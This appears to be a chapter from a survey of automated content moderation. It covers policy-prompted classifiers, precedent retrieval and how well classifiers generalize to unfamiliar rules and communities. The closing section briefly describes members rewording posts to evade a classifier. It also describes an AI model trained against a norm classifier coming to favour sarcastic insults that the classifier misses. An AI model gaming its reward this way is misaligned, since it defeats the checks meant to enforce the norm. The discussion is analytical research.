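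Those detailed rules came from Hive, a company whose software applies six of Bluesky's nine main labels, such as nudity and self-harm. Bluesky's human moderators apply the other three, "rude", "intolerance" and "threat", and their instructions are not public. So the best evidence that detailed rules help concerns labels that are fairly easy to specify, and "rude", the label closest to a civility rule, had the least written guidance.

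Google's Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.60 on the random posts when given the full policy. It found 67% of the violations, and 55% of its flags were correct. Bluesky's own system made no false flags but scored 0.22 because it found only 12% of the violations. GPT-5.6 scored 0.41 with the same policy text, so the score depends a good deal on which model applies the policy.

Two models may also pick out different parts of a policy. Majumdar and colleagues asked Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 to quote the rules that supported their verdicts on posts Bluesky had moderated. About 40% of the policy's 177 rules were never cited by either model. The models cited much the same rules when their verdicts matched and different ones when they didn't. For an obscene taunt about Christ, Gemma cited hostility to Christians and chose "intolerance", while Qwen cited crude language and chose "rude". Two of the researchers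 then judged which model had decided each disputed case better, but their agreement was only fair (a kappa of 0.27), so the text didn't settle these cases for people either.

When a prompted model makes a bad decision, it is hard to tell whether the policy was badly written or the model misapplied it. Palla and colleagues recommend recording every change to the prompt and the reason for it, as programmers do with code. A moderator can then at least check whether a run of odd removals began when the prompt was changed, even if only its formatting was.

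### Training a model to follow whatever policy it receives

A model given a policy in its prompt may still classify text by the notion of hate speech or harassment it learned in training, and nobody will notice if the policy is conventional. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, tried to make this shortcut useless. CoPE, a 9-billion-parameter model built on Google's Gemma 2, takes a policy and a piece of text and returns a 1 or a 0.

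The method, called contradictory example training, pairs the same text with policies that require opposite verdicts. One hate-speech policy might forbid slights against a long list of groups, and another might forbid only threats of violence against a few. If three out of five policies forbid a text, a model that ignores the policy will give the same answer all five times and be right at most three times, so it has to use the policy's wording to do better.

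This works only if each policy gives a definite answer, because a vague policy would let the model fall back on its own idea of what is offensive. The researchers therefore refined every policy in a loop:

1. Write a policy.
2. Have Claude 3 Opus reword it as heavily as possible without changing the meaning, then tidy the result.
3. Have SafetyKit, a moderation tool that runs on GPT-4, label the same texts under both wordings.
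4. Look at the texts whose labels differ, decide which label is more faithful to the policy, and rewrite the policy to remove the ambiguity.
5. Repeat until the two sets of labels agree with an F1 above 0.9.

Each of seven kinds of harm had five policies, a moderate one and four variations on it that ranged from very permissive to very strict. Some harms also had versions with small edits, such as taking one group off the protected list, bringing the total for each of those harms to between 15 and 25.

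The loop measures how consistently one AI tool, SafetyKit, assigns labels when the wording changes, although Chakrabarti and colleagues describe the 0.9 threshold as agreement between people. People reviewed only the mismatches, so if SafetyKit made the same error with both wordings, nobody would have checked the label.

The researchers tested CoPE on texts and policy variations they had kept out of training, and these were the F1 scores in percent:

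| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91 | 87 |
| Hate speech (Ethos, an outside dataset) | 84 | 84 |
| Incivility towards others in a conversation | 90 | 75 |
| Sexual content | 89 | 82 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 |

These are good results for a model that runs on a single graphics card, although GPT-4o is now an old comparison. Except on the outside data, the test favours CoPE, because its makers wrote the policies and produced the labels by the same method as the training data. GPT-4o scored 30 on harassment because it flagged very little. Its flags were all correct, but it found only 17% of the violations.

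The policies behind the 90 for incivility deliberately left out anything that would require a judgment about a poster's intentions or about facts outside the text. A moderator enforcing a civility rule couldn't use them to catch "Lovely work, did you do it with your eyes shut?" The repair forum would have to turn "No low-effort posts" into something like its third draft before CoPE could apply it reliably, so moderators would still have to do most of the work of defining the rule. Chakrabarti and colleagues suggest that this may be an advantage because it forces moderators to state their criteria. Palla and colleagues worry that if models do best with tidy rules, platforms may come to prefer them even where a rule's purpose calls for judgment.

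A model trained to accept different policies may still apply them badly. Majumdar and colleagues gave Bluesky's policy to Shieldstral, a 2026 model designed to accept different policies, and it flagged 34% of a random sample of Bluesky posts. The general-purpose Mistral model it was based on flagged about 10%, and annotators found violations in under 3%.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (2025) also takes a written policy as input. It writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, whereas CoPE gives only the 1 or 0. A moderator can check the reasoning for signs that a clause was misapplied, though generating it takes time. CoPE answers in under a fifth of a second, fast enough to check a post before it appears. Chakrabarti and colleagues did not include OpenAI's model in their tests.

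A developer can also use a written policy to train an ordinary classifier. The developer writes a "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content, has a language model generate many examples of each, and trains the classifier on them. Anthropic used this method to build the constitutional classifiers it described in 2025, which screen requests to Claude and its answers. When the policy changes, the developer generates new examples and retrains, which is much cheaper than paying people to relabel. But the classifier learns the generating model's interpretation of the constitution. If that model interprets "low-effort" as "short", every example of a low-effort post will be short, and the classifier will learn to identify low-effort posts by their length.

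Reddit has begun to offer its moderators classifiers that read written policy. According to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026), a tool called Rules Hub uses language models to judge whether a post violates the "intent" of a subreddit's rule. Reddit's announcement, quoted by Social Media Today, says moderators can choose which rules the tool enforces and whether violations are queued for review, filtered or removed. They can also preview results and read a log of the tool's actions. Reddit tested it with more than 700 communities and opened it to new subreddits in August 2026, with a wider release planned for later that year. The company has said the tool isn't ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) reports that Rules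 Hub and related tools will eventually take over AutoModerator's enforcement work.

In Fuller's terms, Reddit has told the model to follow a rule's purpose over its wording. The model has to infer that purpose, usually from a line or two of text. On the repair forum, a moderator could test "No low-effort posts" on last month's posts to see whether the model keeps the ceiling photograph. If it doesn't, the moderator can reword the rule and test the new wording on fresh posts.

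### Deciding by precedent

Courts in common-law countries decide many cases by analogy with earlier ones. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) adapts this practice for moderation.

First, a program retrieves old cases that resemble the new one. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the program picks the nearest. A common measure of closeness between two such lists $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them,

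$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Second, a person or a language model goes through the retrieved cases and marks each as a precedent or as not applicable. Third, the program derives the verdict from the decisions in the cases marked as precedents.

For the ceiling post, the program might retrieve these:

| Old post | Decision | Does it apply? |
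|---|---|---|
| Sharp photograph of a cracked ceiling, "Is this serious?" | kept | yes |
| Sharp photograph of a cracked wall, "Dangerous?" | kept | yes |
| Sharp photograph of a cracked tile, "Worth fixing?" | removed | yes |
| Blurred photograph of a damp ceiling, "Thoughts?" | removed | no, nobody can see the fault |

The precedents favour keeping the post by two to one. A reviewer who thinks the blurred photograph is relevant would get a tie. Using precedents avoids the need to define "effort", but someone still has to decide which differences matter, and that takes much the same kind of judgment.

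Chen and Zhang compared this method with the use of written rules or guidelines. They recruited 35 people from three subreddits to judge old comments from NormVio, and 60 from a survey site to rate the toxicity of social media posts on a five-point scale. A language model did the same tasks. Each decision with precedents used 15 retrieved cases. Accuracy meant agreement with what the moderators had done or with how raters from the same group had answered. The gains from precedents, in percentage points, were:

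| Whose standard | Human judges | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 | 10.6 |
| Raters who had seen toxic content but not been its target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Raters who had been its target | 19.1 | 20.8 |

The differences were statistically significant for every subreddit except r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour. Its moderators tended to be lenient in doubtful cases, which Chen and Zhang think may explain the result.

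A further comparison shows where the gains came from. After marking the precedents, the human judges also gave their own verdict, which did not have to follow from the cases they had chosen. In the four groups where precedents had helped, these free verdicts were no more accurate than those of people who had only read the rules. So reading 15 similar cases did little to change how people judged. What raised accuracy was binding them to the decisions in the cases they considered relevant. (On r/AmItheAsshole it was the other way round, and the free verdicts beat the rules by 20 points.)

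Before copying this method, a forum should consider that a binding precedent assumes the old decision was right. The test also scored each verdict by whether it matched an old decision, so a judge who disagreed with the moderators for good reason would lose points.

### Adding cases while the answer options stay the same

Mazzoni and Failla looked more closely at what precedents add when a classifier already has the rules. They tested two "System One" models, Jev and Laya. Like language models, these accept instructions in ordinary language, but they choose from a list of answers and give each a probability instead of writing text. In each test, a model was given a comment and had to name the rule the comment broke or answer "no rules broken". An answer counted as exact only if it matched the recorded outcome.

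Their main comparison kept the list of possible answers fixed and gave the model either all the rules or all the rules plus the five most similar decided cases. The list has to stay fixed because precedents can make the task easier for reasons that have little to do with the norm. If the list contains only rules broken in the retrieved cases, there are fewer ways to be wrong. In one test, Jev scored 58.3% with such a short list and no rule text, but it named the right rule for only 26.5% of the violations. With all the rules and the cases, it scored lower overall (53.6%) but named the right rule for 43.9%. The short list had pushed it towards answering "no rules broken", and the test was designed so that this was correct for half the comments.

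With the full list in both conditions, the percentages of exact answers were:

| Test | Jev, rules only | Jev, rules and cases | Laya, rules only | Laya, rules and cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six large subreddits | 52.7 | 65.1 | 38.1 | 36.7 |
| Reddit test set (PluRule) | 48.4 | 53.6 | 35.8 | 37.1 |
| Facebook's hate-speech policy | 29.4 | 51.6 | 6.2 | 15.5 |

Jev's unrounded gains were 12.35, 5.20 and 22.20 points, each with a margin of error under two points. On the PluRule test set, a program that always answers "no rules broken" would score 50%, and Jev beat that score only when it was given the cases.

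For the six large subreddits, the cases could come from anywhere in the same subreddit's data except the discussion containing the comment being classified. In a stricter version that drew cases only from the separate training data, Jev still gained 11 to 13 points on two sets of comments.

Much of the gain came from identifying which rule a post broke. In the six subreddits, Jev's accuracy at judging whether a comment broke any rule rose from 64.4% to 71.1%, a little over half of the total improvement. On the Facebook data it rose from 71.2% to 76.6%, only about a quarter of the 22-point total. Facebook's policy has 41 headings, several of which might cover the same sentence, and the cases show which heading the annotators preferred. A forum that only needs to decide whether to keep a post should therefore expect a gain closer to six points than twenty.

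Mazzoni and Failla also reversed the comparison by giving Jev the cases first and then adding the text of the rules, with answers limited to rules that appeared in the cases. The text made almost no difference. The share of exact answers went from 72.5% to 71.1% in the six subreddits, from 58.3% to 58.2% on the Reddit test set and from 50.9% to 50.8% on the Facebook data. Jev did slightly better on the Facebook data (52.5%) when arbitrary codes replaced the names of the headings. With similar cases and a short list of possible answers, it could sort new sentences by resemblance without information about what the categories covered.

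The result most relevant to the repair forum is that adding past cases did not improve Jev's accuracy on "low effort" rules. The Reddit test set has 21 pairs of comments under these rules, each with one violation and one acceptable comment. With a fuller version of the input, Jev answered 38.1% exactly, both with the rules alone and with the cases added. The retrieved cases included one under the same rule for only 19% of these violations, compared with 52% for civility rules, where accuracy rose from 62.2% to 65.3%. Twenty-one pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but it makes sense that precedents help less here, since low-effort comments may be about anything, and a program that searches by topic and wording has no good way to find others that are lazy in the same way.

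Laya gained much less. It lost 1.4 points in the six subreddits but gained 1.4 on the Reddit test set and about nine on the Facebook data, where it started very low. Given only Facebook's rules, it flagged every violation but put just 10% under the right heading.

Precedents made Laya worse on two sets of posts labelled as offensive or not. Without them, it ranked an offensive post above an inoffensive one 80% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. With five labelled examples as precedents, these figures fell to 70% and 52%, and Laya classified 97% of posts in the second set as offensive. Its accuracy on that set fell from 56% to 43% while its F1 rose from 57.3 to 59.3, so F1 alone would wrongly suggest an improvement. Precedents slightly improved Jev's ranking on both sets.

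Jev also reports how confident it is in each choice, and the figure carries useful information. Mazzoni and Failla looked at the decisions with a confidence of at least 0.8:

| Test | All decisions correct | Share with confidence of 0.8 or more | Correct among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six large subreddits | 65.1% | 45.0% | 79.5% |
| Reddit test set | 53.6% | 41.0% | 67.6% |
| Facebook's policy (cases only, coded headings) | 51.0% | 35.5% | 75.8% |
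| Bluesky posts (safe or unsafe) | 86.7% | 71.9% | 94.3% |

In every test the confident decisions were more accurate than the rest. But decisions with a confidence of 0.8 or higher should be right at least 80% of the time, and Jev's were right only 68% of the time on the Reddit test set. A forum can use Jev's confidence scores to decide which posts a person should see first, but would have to check them against its own decisions before letting Jev decide cases without human review. Laya's confidence scores were much less useful, since only 2% of its decisions in the six subreddits reached 0.8, and half of those were wrong.

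The set-up has other limits. The study tested only two models, too few to establish how classifiers in general respond to precedents, and the difference between them may have many causes. The models judged Reddit comments without the surrounding thread. The researchers always retrieved five cases for the main comparison, so they don't know whether two or twenty would have worked better. Their single-answer format also excluded sentences that broke several rules.

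### When similar cases mislead

On the Bluesky posts, two teams got opposite results from showing a model the most similar cases. Majumdar and colleagues gave models ten decided posts for each of Bluesky's labels, along with ten safe posts. They chose the ten at random, by closeness to the average post with that label, or by similarity to the post under review. Posts close to the average worked best. With the most similar posts, performance fell sharply because the models flagged too much, especially as "rude". Mazzoni and Failla used text descriptions of the images in the same collection and found that showing the five most similar posts improved both models. The chance of ranking an unsafe post above a safe one rose from 89% to 94% for Jev and from 52% to 66% for Laya.

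The choice of safe examples may explain the difference, although the teams also used different models and labels. Mazzoni and Failla retrieved the nearest posts, whether safe or unsafe. The other experiment retrieved close matches only for violations and took its safe examples from a general collection of posts by verified organisations. The classifier would then see a harmless joke alongside ten rude posts that resembled it and ten harmless posts that didn't, which makes the joke look rude. A forum that keeps a library of removed posts should therefore also keep acceptable posts that resemble them, such as the repair forum's "The boiler clicks three times and goes out".

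### How much of a standard is in its text

Jev's gains depend on the model as well as the text it is given, so they don't show that 12 points of a subreddit's standard are in its cases and the rest in its rules. A better model might get more from the same text, and a model has already learned a good deal about civility and hate speech before it is given any rule. The gains also depend on whether the forum has a similar case on file. Even with both rules and cases, Jev misclassified about a third of the comments in the six subreddits.

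The experiments do support the more modest claim that rules, as communities write them, leave out information that affects moderators' decisions, and that past cases supply some of it. How much they supply depends on which standard the classifier should match. In the Reddit experiments, the correct labels were the moderators' own decisions, and precedents helped a lot. The researchers labelled the Bluesky posts using the written definitions, and there the policy text and the examples worked about equally well. Gemini 3.5 scored 0.60 with the full policy and 0.59 with typical examples, and Gemma 4 scored 0.52 and 0.47. It isn't surprising that a text is enough to recover labels that people produced by reading it. The examples also cost Gemini users nearly three times as much, because the model had to process many extra images for every post.

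The main objection to precedents is that they can lead a classifier to repeat past bias. Kim and colleagues found that moderators in some subreddits had often removed complaints about moderators. When a member posts a new complaint about moderators, a program that looks for similar cases will find those removals and recommend removing the new complaint too. Written rules offer some protection, because few forums would publish a rule against criticising the moderators. Precedents may also preserve inconsistency. If two similar posts received different decisions because different moderators were on duty, the decision on a third depends on which of the two the search ranks higher.

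A classifier trained on the same decisions has the same bias, but nobody can see it in the weights. With precedents, a member can ask which cases led to a removal, and a moderator can review them and delete any bad ones. Chen and Zhang count this as a benefit of recording the cases behind each judgment. But as Mazzoni and Failla point out, knowing where a bias came from doesn't remove it. Somebody has to read the cases and be willing to overrule a colleague. The forum should also keep the classifier's own unreviewed verdicts out of the library, or an early mistake will be cited in support of later ones.

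Precedents also go out of date. When the repair forum drops its requirement for a model number, the revised policy applies from the next post, but the library still contains 400 removals made under the old rule until the moderators withdraw them.

Finally, a library of past decisions doesn't cover new kinds of cases. Suppose "Strong smell of gas, what do I do?" is the first post of its kind. The nearest old posts might be "Strong smell of paint, what do I do?" and "Strong smell from the drain, any ideas?", both of which the moderators removed as low-effort. The similarities all point to removal. Only the written exception for emergencies in the forum's records would keep the post up.

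## How classifiers perform on norms they were not trained on

A post about a smell of gas is new to a forum that has only discussed paint and drains, and no training example covers it. A classifier can meet several other kinds of novelty, and doing well on one doesn't guarantee doing well on another. On the repair forum they might look like this:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Wording | A member who used to write "you idiot" now writes "Lovely work, did you do it with your eyes shut?" |
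| Rule | The moderators ban links to shops |
| Community | A gardening forum borrows the classifier |
| Culture | The forum opens a section in another language, whose speakers find different remarks rude |
| Date | Members start to post text that a language model wrote |
| The author's aim | A member rewords a post until the classifier lets it through |

Researchers test a classifier on new rules or communities by keeping some of them out of training. Each one kept out is a held-out norm.

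### New rules and new communities

Lemmy, a Reddit-like network of independently run discussion sites, publishes its moderators' logs. In *Asking For It* (2026), Samory, Pamfile and colleagues used these logs to collect 19,016 comments that moderators had removed and 21,518 that had stayed up, from 413 communities. They used the moderator's stated reason to match each removal to a rule in force at the time.

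The ModQ system takes a comment and the community's full list of rules, and identifies which rule, if any, the comment breaks. It has two versions, both built on BERT and small enough to train on one graphics card. ModQ-Select scores every rule against the comment and picks the one with the highest score. ModQ-Extract marks the part of the rule list that applies. While training ModQ-Extract, the researchers shuffled and renumbered the rules and left one out at random, sometimes the correct one, so that the model could not do well by memorising which rule number was usually correct.

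On new comments from communities in its training data, ModQ-Select had macro-F1 scores of 0.87 for incivility, 0.78 for off-topic comments and 0.76 for format violations. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for comments in a category and the F1 for comments outside it.

Samory and colleagues also held out 20 whole communities and 20 rules from training. Both versions of ModQ and two earlier systems, including the NormVio classifier, did worse on these than on those seen in training. ModQ still outperformed the earlier systems in nearly every category, by a wider margin on the held-out rules. The paper shows the held-out scores only in a chart, so the ranking of the systems is clearer than the size of the drop.

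The held-out rules were probably less new to the classifier than "held-out" suggests. Each was one rule in one community, so "No personal attacks" from one forum could be in the test while a nearly identical rule from another forum was in the training data. The scoring was also generous, because a prediction counted as correct if the chosen rule was in the right category, even if it was the wrong rule. The results are good evidence that a classifier can apply a common type of rule to a forum that words it differently, but much weaker evidence that it can apply a type of rule that no training community had.

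In *MoMoE*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a separate small language model, called an expert, on each of seven subreddits, including r/science, r/politics and r/changemyview. They tested the system on 30 other subreddits. For a comment from an unfamiliar subreddit, another program estimates which of the seven the comment most resembles, and the system combines the decisions of the experts for the closest ones. The researchers also trained five experts on types of violation, such as incivility or low-effort and off-topic comments, instead of subreddits.

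On the 30 unseen subreddits, the best version with subreddit experts reached an F1 of 0.72, the best with violation experts reached 0.67, and one model trained on all seven subreddits at once reached 0.66. Half of the test comments were violations, and a program that removed every comment would score 0.67 on such a test. The subreddit experts averaged about 0.74 on the seven subreddits they knew, so moving to new communities seems to have lowered their score only slightly. However, even 0.74 is only about 0.07 above the score for removing every comment, so the experts had only a small advantage to lose.

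Scores also varied widely between subreddits. With Llama as the underlying model, the subreddit experts scored 0.78 on r/Overwatch, a video-game forum, and 0.45 on r/hillaryclinton, a forum about a presidential candidate. One of the seven training subreddits was r/Games, whose moderators may object to much the same comments as those of r/Overwatch. A candidate's supporters, however, may remove criticism that r/politics would keep. The violation experts' scores varied much less, from 0.58 to 0.69, and Goyal and colleagues attribute this to the experts' focus on conduct that most communities forbid. If the repair forum's norms were unusual, the violation experts would be the safer choice, but the forum would first have to check those experts on some of its own decisions.

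### Local rules without local training

ModQ and MoMoE learned from moderators' decisions in other communities. Kachwala and colleagues tested whether general-purpose models can apply local rules without such training. Their benchmark, PluRule, contains 13,371 violations of 2,885 rules in 1,989 subreddits. It pairs each violation with a comment from the same discussion that moderators had left alone. The model is given all the subreddit's rules and must pick the one that a comment broke or answer "No rules broken".

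GPT-5.2 reached at most 57.7% accuracy, compared with the 50% it would have scored by always answering "No rules broken". It named the right rule for 43% of the violations and passed 72% of the acceptable comments. Adding the discussion, the original post and labels for who wrote what to the comment raised its accuracy by less than three points. Three open models from the Qwen family scored at most 52.4%, and the versions that reason at length before answering did worse than those that don't.

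GPT-5.2 scored 69% on civility rules and 63% on rules about self-promotion, but only 47% on rules that demand evidence, 44% on relevance and 43% on low effort. Kachwala and colleagues conclude that models can enforce universal norms but can't adapt to local ones. The scores on civility and self-promotion, the most widespread types of rule, fit this conclusion. But across all types, accuracy rose only weakly with the number of subreddits that had such a rule. The correlations ranged from .11 to .40 depending on the model, and only one was statistically significant.

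The low-effort figure covers only comments, because PluRule excludes violations in the posts that open discussions. Low-effort rules often apply to those posts. The r/santamonica rule, for example, requires an adequate description. It is therefore still unknown how well GPT-5.2 would judge the ceiling photograph.

### What PluRule counts as an error

PluRule gives a model no credit for noticing a violation but naming the wrong rule, which matters because one comment can break two rules. The labels come from moderators' replies, such as "Your comment violates Rule 2". A program compared each reply with the subreddit's rules, kept 672,493 replies that matched a rule and discarded 174,412 that resembled several. Further filtering reduced the matched replies to the final 13,371. Three of the researchers read 100 of the replies, and their labels agreed with the program's on 96. But a comment can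 still be ambiguous when the moderator's reply is clear, because a moderator who sees two violations may mention only one.

The r/santamonica comment about the hotel owner, Dell, may be such a case. GPT-5.2 chose the rule on respecting other redditors over the one on paid shills because it treated "right wing a-hole" as a personal attack. But the commenter was insulting Dell, and the rule protects users of the forum. A better reason for the same choice is that the commenter told another member "You must work for Dell", and the rule calls for disagreeing gracefully. A moderator who only wanted to know whether to remove the comment would still have received the right advice.

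Partial credit could raise scores considerably. When Mazzoni and Failla gave Jev only the rules from Facebook's hate-speech policy, it gave the exact answer for 29% of the sentences but correctly judged whether any rule was broken for 71%. The gap would probably be smaller for a subreddit, which has far fewer rules than the 41 headings in Facebook's policy.

The "compliant" labels also contain errors. PluRule labels a comment compliant if no moderator replied to it, and moderators miss most violations. Goyal and colleagues cite an estimate that 6–7% of Reddit comments violate a community norm. If the same share of PluRule's "compliant" comments are really violations, correcting the labels could change a model's accuracy by about three points. The share may be higher, because Kachwala and colleagues preferred comments with low vote scores and took them from discussions where someone had already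 broken a rule.

The comments date from 2005 to 2023, but the rules are those in force in November 2025. The rule that the moderator cited must have survived in similar words, or the program would not have matched it. Other rules on the list may be newer than the moderator's decision, which would give the model more chances to be wrong.

Newer results are scarce and no more encouraging. Mazzoni and Failla used almost the same test set. Jev's highest score was 58.3%, but at that score it named the right rule for only about a quarter of the violations. When given all the rules and five similar cases, Jev named the right rule for 44% of violations, about as often as GPT-5.2, but it passed only 63% of acceptable comments. GPT-5.2 is no longer current, and a stronger model may do better. The faults in the labels probably make all these systems look somewhat worse than they are.

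### From balanced tests to live forums

Because half the items in these tests are violations, a classifier's precision looks higher than it would be on a live forum. The difference is largest where violations are rare. Suppose 1% of posts break a rule, and a classifier catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable posts. Out of 10,000 posts, it flags 90 of the 100 violations and 495 of the 9,900 acceptable posts. Of its 585 flags, 90 are right, a precision of about 15%. On a balanced test, the same classifier would have a precision of about 95%.

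In general, if $\pi$ is the share of posts that are violations, $r$ the recall and $f$ the share of acceptable posts that the classifier flags, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

On a balanced test, $\pi$ is one half, so the false-alarm rate can be calculated from the precision $p$ and recall $r$ as $f = r(1-p)/p$. Goyal and colleagues report the precision and recall of several systems on the 30 unseen subreddits. The last two columns show estimates, based on those figures, of how the systems would perform where 5% of comments are violations. The estimates are approximate because the reported figures are averages over subreddits.

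| System | F1 in the test | Recall | Precision in the test | Acceptable comments flagged | Precision with 5% violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subreddit experts (Llama) | 0.67 | 73% | 63% | 43% | 8% |
| Violation experts (Llama) | 0.64 | 80% | 53% | 71% | 6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, no training | 0.57 | 44% | 78% | 12% | 16% |
| GPT-4o, no training | 0.52 | 38% | 82% | 8% | 19% |

The trained experts have a clearly higher F1 score than GPT-4o on the balanced test, but in live use more than nine in ten of their flags would be wrong. GPT-4o's flags would be right more than twice as often, although it would miss over 60% of the violations. The violation experts' flags would be barely more accurate than picking comments at random, which would be right 5% of the time. Goyal and colleagues recognise that these experts flag too much and recommend using them only where a moderator checks the results.

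They also ran a direct test on two subreddits where 5% of the comments were violations. The best version scored a violation higher than an acceptable comment 90% of the time on r/Overwatch and 71% of the time on r/hillaryclinton. Its macro-F1 scores were 0.49 and 0.47. A program that flagged nothing would also get 0.49, the average of an F1 of 0 for violations and 0.97 for acceptable comments. On r/Overwatch, the classifier ranked comments well but flagged far too many. Raising the score needed to flag a comment could fix much of this, if moderators choose that score using a sample with the natural proportion of violations.

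The same calculation applies to GPT-5.2 on local rules, where it wrongly flagged about 28% of PluRule's acceptable comments. At that rate, on a forum where 5% of comments are violations, only about 16% of its flags would be correct even if it caught every violation. It might do better in practice, because PluRule takes its acceptable comments from the same discussions as the violations, and ordinary comments are easier to classify.

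### New wording and other people's definitions

Researchers have long tested hate-speech classifiers on datasets the classifiers were not trained on. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of four English datasets, in which classifiers lost 2 to 30 points of macro-F1 when tested this way. It also describes an analysis by Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko, who attribute such losses to differences in how the datasets define offensive content and in the topics they cover, which vary because their creators collected posts in different ways.

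A difference in definition can lower the score of a perfect classifier. Suppose that out of 1,000 posts, 100 attack a group of people and another 200 only contain swearing. One dataset labels all 300 as offensive and another labels only the 100. A classifier that reproduces the first set of labels exactly will have a precision of 33% and an F1 of 0.5 on the second. More training data labelled the first way wouldn't help, because the classifier already reproduces those labels. Someone has to decide whether swearing alone breaks the rule.

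Mazzoni and Failla ran Detoxify, a family of toxicity classifiers, on two datasets that were not used to train it. Its multilingual version correctly classified 81% of the tweets in OLID but only 58% of the posts in HateXplain. Laya scored 60% on HateXplain while flagging almost nothing. Anyone who had read only the OLID result would have expected far too much of Detoxify on HateXplain, although that task may simply have been harder, since Mazzoni and Failla had left out the posts labelled as hateful and kept only offensive and normal ones.

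*PersonaHate* (2026) describes a way to train classifiers on hate speech that language models generate while imitating different kinds of people. One classifier trained this way scored an F1 of 89.8% on a test set that language models also wrote, but 70.9% on HateXplain, which contains text written by people. The difference may be partly because the first test set resembles the training text, but it is hard to say how much, since the two test sets also use different labels.

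A classifier can fail when the wording changes, even if the norm's definition stays the same. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reviews evidence that classifiers rely on particular slurs or the names of minorities, and so miss hatred expressed in other ways. In language models' numerical representations of text, explicit hate speech is separate from other text, while implicit hate speech is mixed in with harmless posts. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found the same weakness in Bangla, where models that did well on standard tests did much worse on implicit hate speech that used sarcasm or emojis. A classifier trained on "you idiot" would have similar trouble with a sarcastic insult such as "Lovely work, did you do it with your eyes shut?"

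Breaking a judgment into smaller questions may help a classifier handle norms it was not trained on. *xList-Hate* (2026) compares ordinary fine-tuning with a checklist of criteria. Researchers fitted each method to one dataset and tested it on the others. Fine-tuned models usually did best on the dataset they were trained on, while the checklist kept more of its performance on the others. When the training data came from *Measuring Hate Speech*, the checklist scored slightly higher, on average, on the other datasets than on that one. But the checklist usually started from a lower score, and fine-tuned models often still scored higher on the unfamiliar data.

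### Other cultures

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, was an early attempt to learn everyday norms in general rather than those of one forum. Its developers trained a language model on about 1.7 million judgments of short descriptions of conduct, largely from American crowd workers. Delphi rated helping a friend as good and helping a friend spread fake news as bad. Within days, users found that new wording could make it fail. It rated genocide as acceptable if they added that it made everybody happy, because the cheerful phrase outweighed the act.

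Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected more fundamentally that Delphi turned some annotators' opinions into verdicts on what people in general ought to do. Better training on the same judgments would not fix this, because they would still come from one population. The developers presented Delphi as a research prototype and warned against taking its output as advice. Today's models make fewer crude mistakes, but a forum whose members don't resemble the annotators has the same reason for caution.

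Most tests of classifiers across cultures are tests across languages. In *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026), researchers trained a classifier on each of 14 languages and tested it on the other 13, for a total of 182 combinations. They list the amount of data, the definitions behind the labels, the dates of the posts and the similarity of the two languages as possible reasons for a poor result. Social and regional context may also matter. Because datasets in different languages usually differ in several of these ways at once, a poor result for one pair does not by itself show that their speakers have different norms. A cleaner test would have people from two cultures label the same translated posts under the same instructions.

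The evidence on new communities is limited because MoMoE and ModQ cover only English-speaking ones. PluRule includes nine languages but is mostly in English.

### Later dates

A standard can also change within one community. Between 2016 and 2020, for example, Reddit's moderators roughly doubled the share of norm-breaking comments they removed. A classifier trained on the earlier removals would have reproduced the laxer enforcement.

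Neither ModQ nor MoMoE was tested for the effect of time. Samory and colleagues divided their comments between training and testing at random, so comments from the same month could be in both. The comments used for MoMoE all come from a nine-month period. To measure the effect, researchers would have to train a classifier on decisions up to a certain date and test it on later ones. Lemmy's logs are well suited to this because they preserve the rules that applied to each removal, which PluRule could not recover for Reddit.

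If accuracy falls after the date, the posts or the norm may have changed. The repair forum could find out which by having its current moderators judge a sample of old posts without seeing the original decisions. If they agree with those decisions as often as moderators usually agree with one another, the norm has probably not changed, and the classifier needs examples of the new kinds of post. If they disagree much more often, the old labels are out of date, and training on more of them would make the classifier worse.

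Counting changes in written rules is a poor substitute for such a test. Van Koevering and colleagues tracked the mix of rule types on Reddit from 2011 to 2023, but three people who sorted a sample of the rules agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.65). A small shift in the mix could therefore reflect inconsistent sorting. Moderators can also change how they apply a rule without changing its text.

### When the classifier supplies the reward or the penalty

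All these tests use posts that people wrote without the classifier in mind. Once passing the classifier brings a reward, authors have a reason to look for its mistakes. Suppose it catches 90% of violations, and that a member rewords a forbidden advertisement ten times. If each version has an independent one-in-ten chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%.$$

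Real attempts aren't independent. Compared with independent attempts, a member is more likely to get a post through if they learn from each refusal, and less likely if every version contains the same banned link. In either case, recall measured on ordinary posts no longer indicates how many violations will get through.

Training an AI model against a norm classifier automates this search. The model produces many answers, the classifier scores them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the classifier consistently misses sarcastic insults, training rewards them along with courtesy. Buyl and colleagues trained a version of Llama-3 with a reward model and found that a reward model can also agree closely with people without passing on their standard to the model it trains.

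Penalties during use create similar incentives. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated groups of AI agents that competed and could report rivals for breaking the rules. Each simulation used one of three settings: marketing products on social media, running rival chatbot services, or fishing a shared lake. The norms came from real documents, such as Meta's advertising standards. An agent lost all further rewards if the system removed it.

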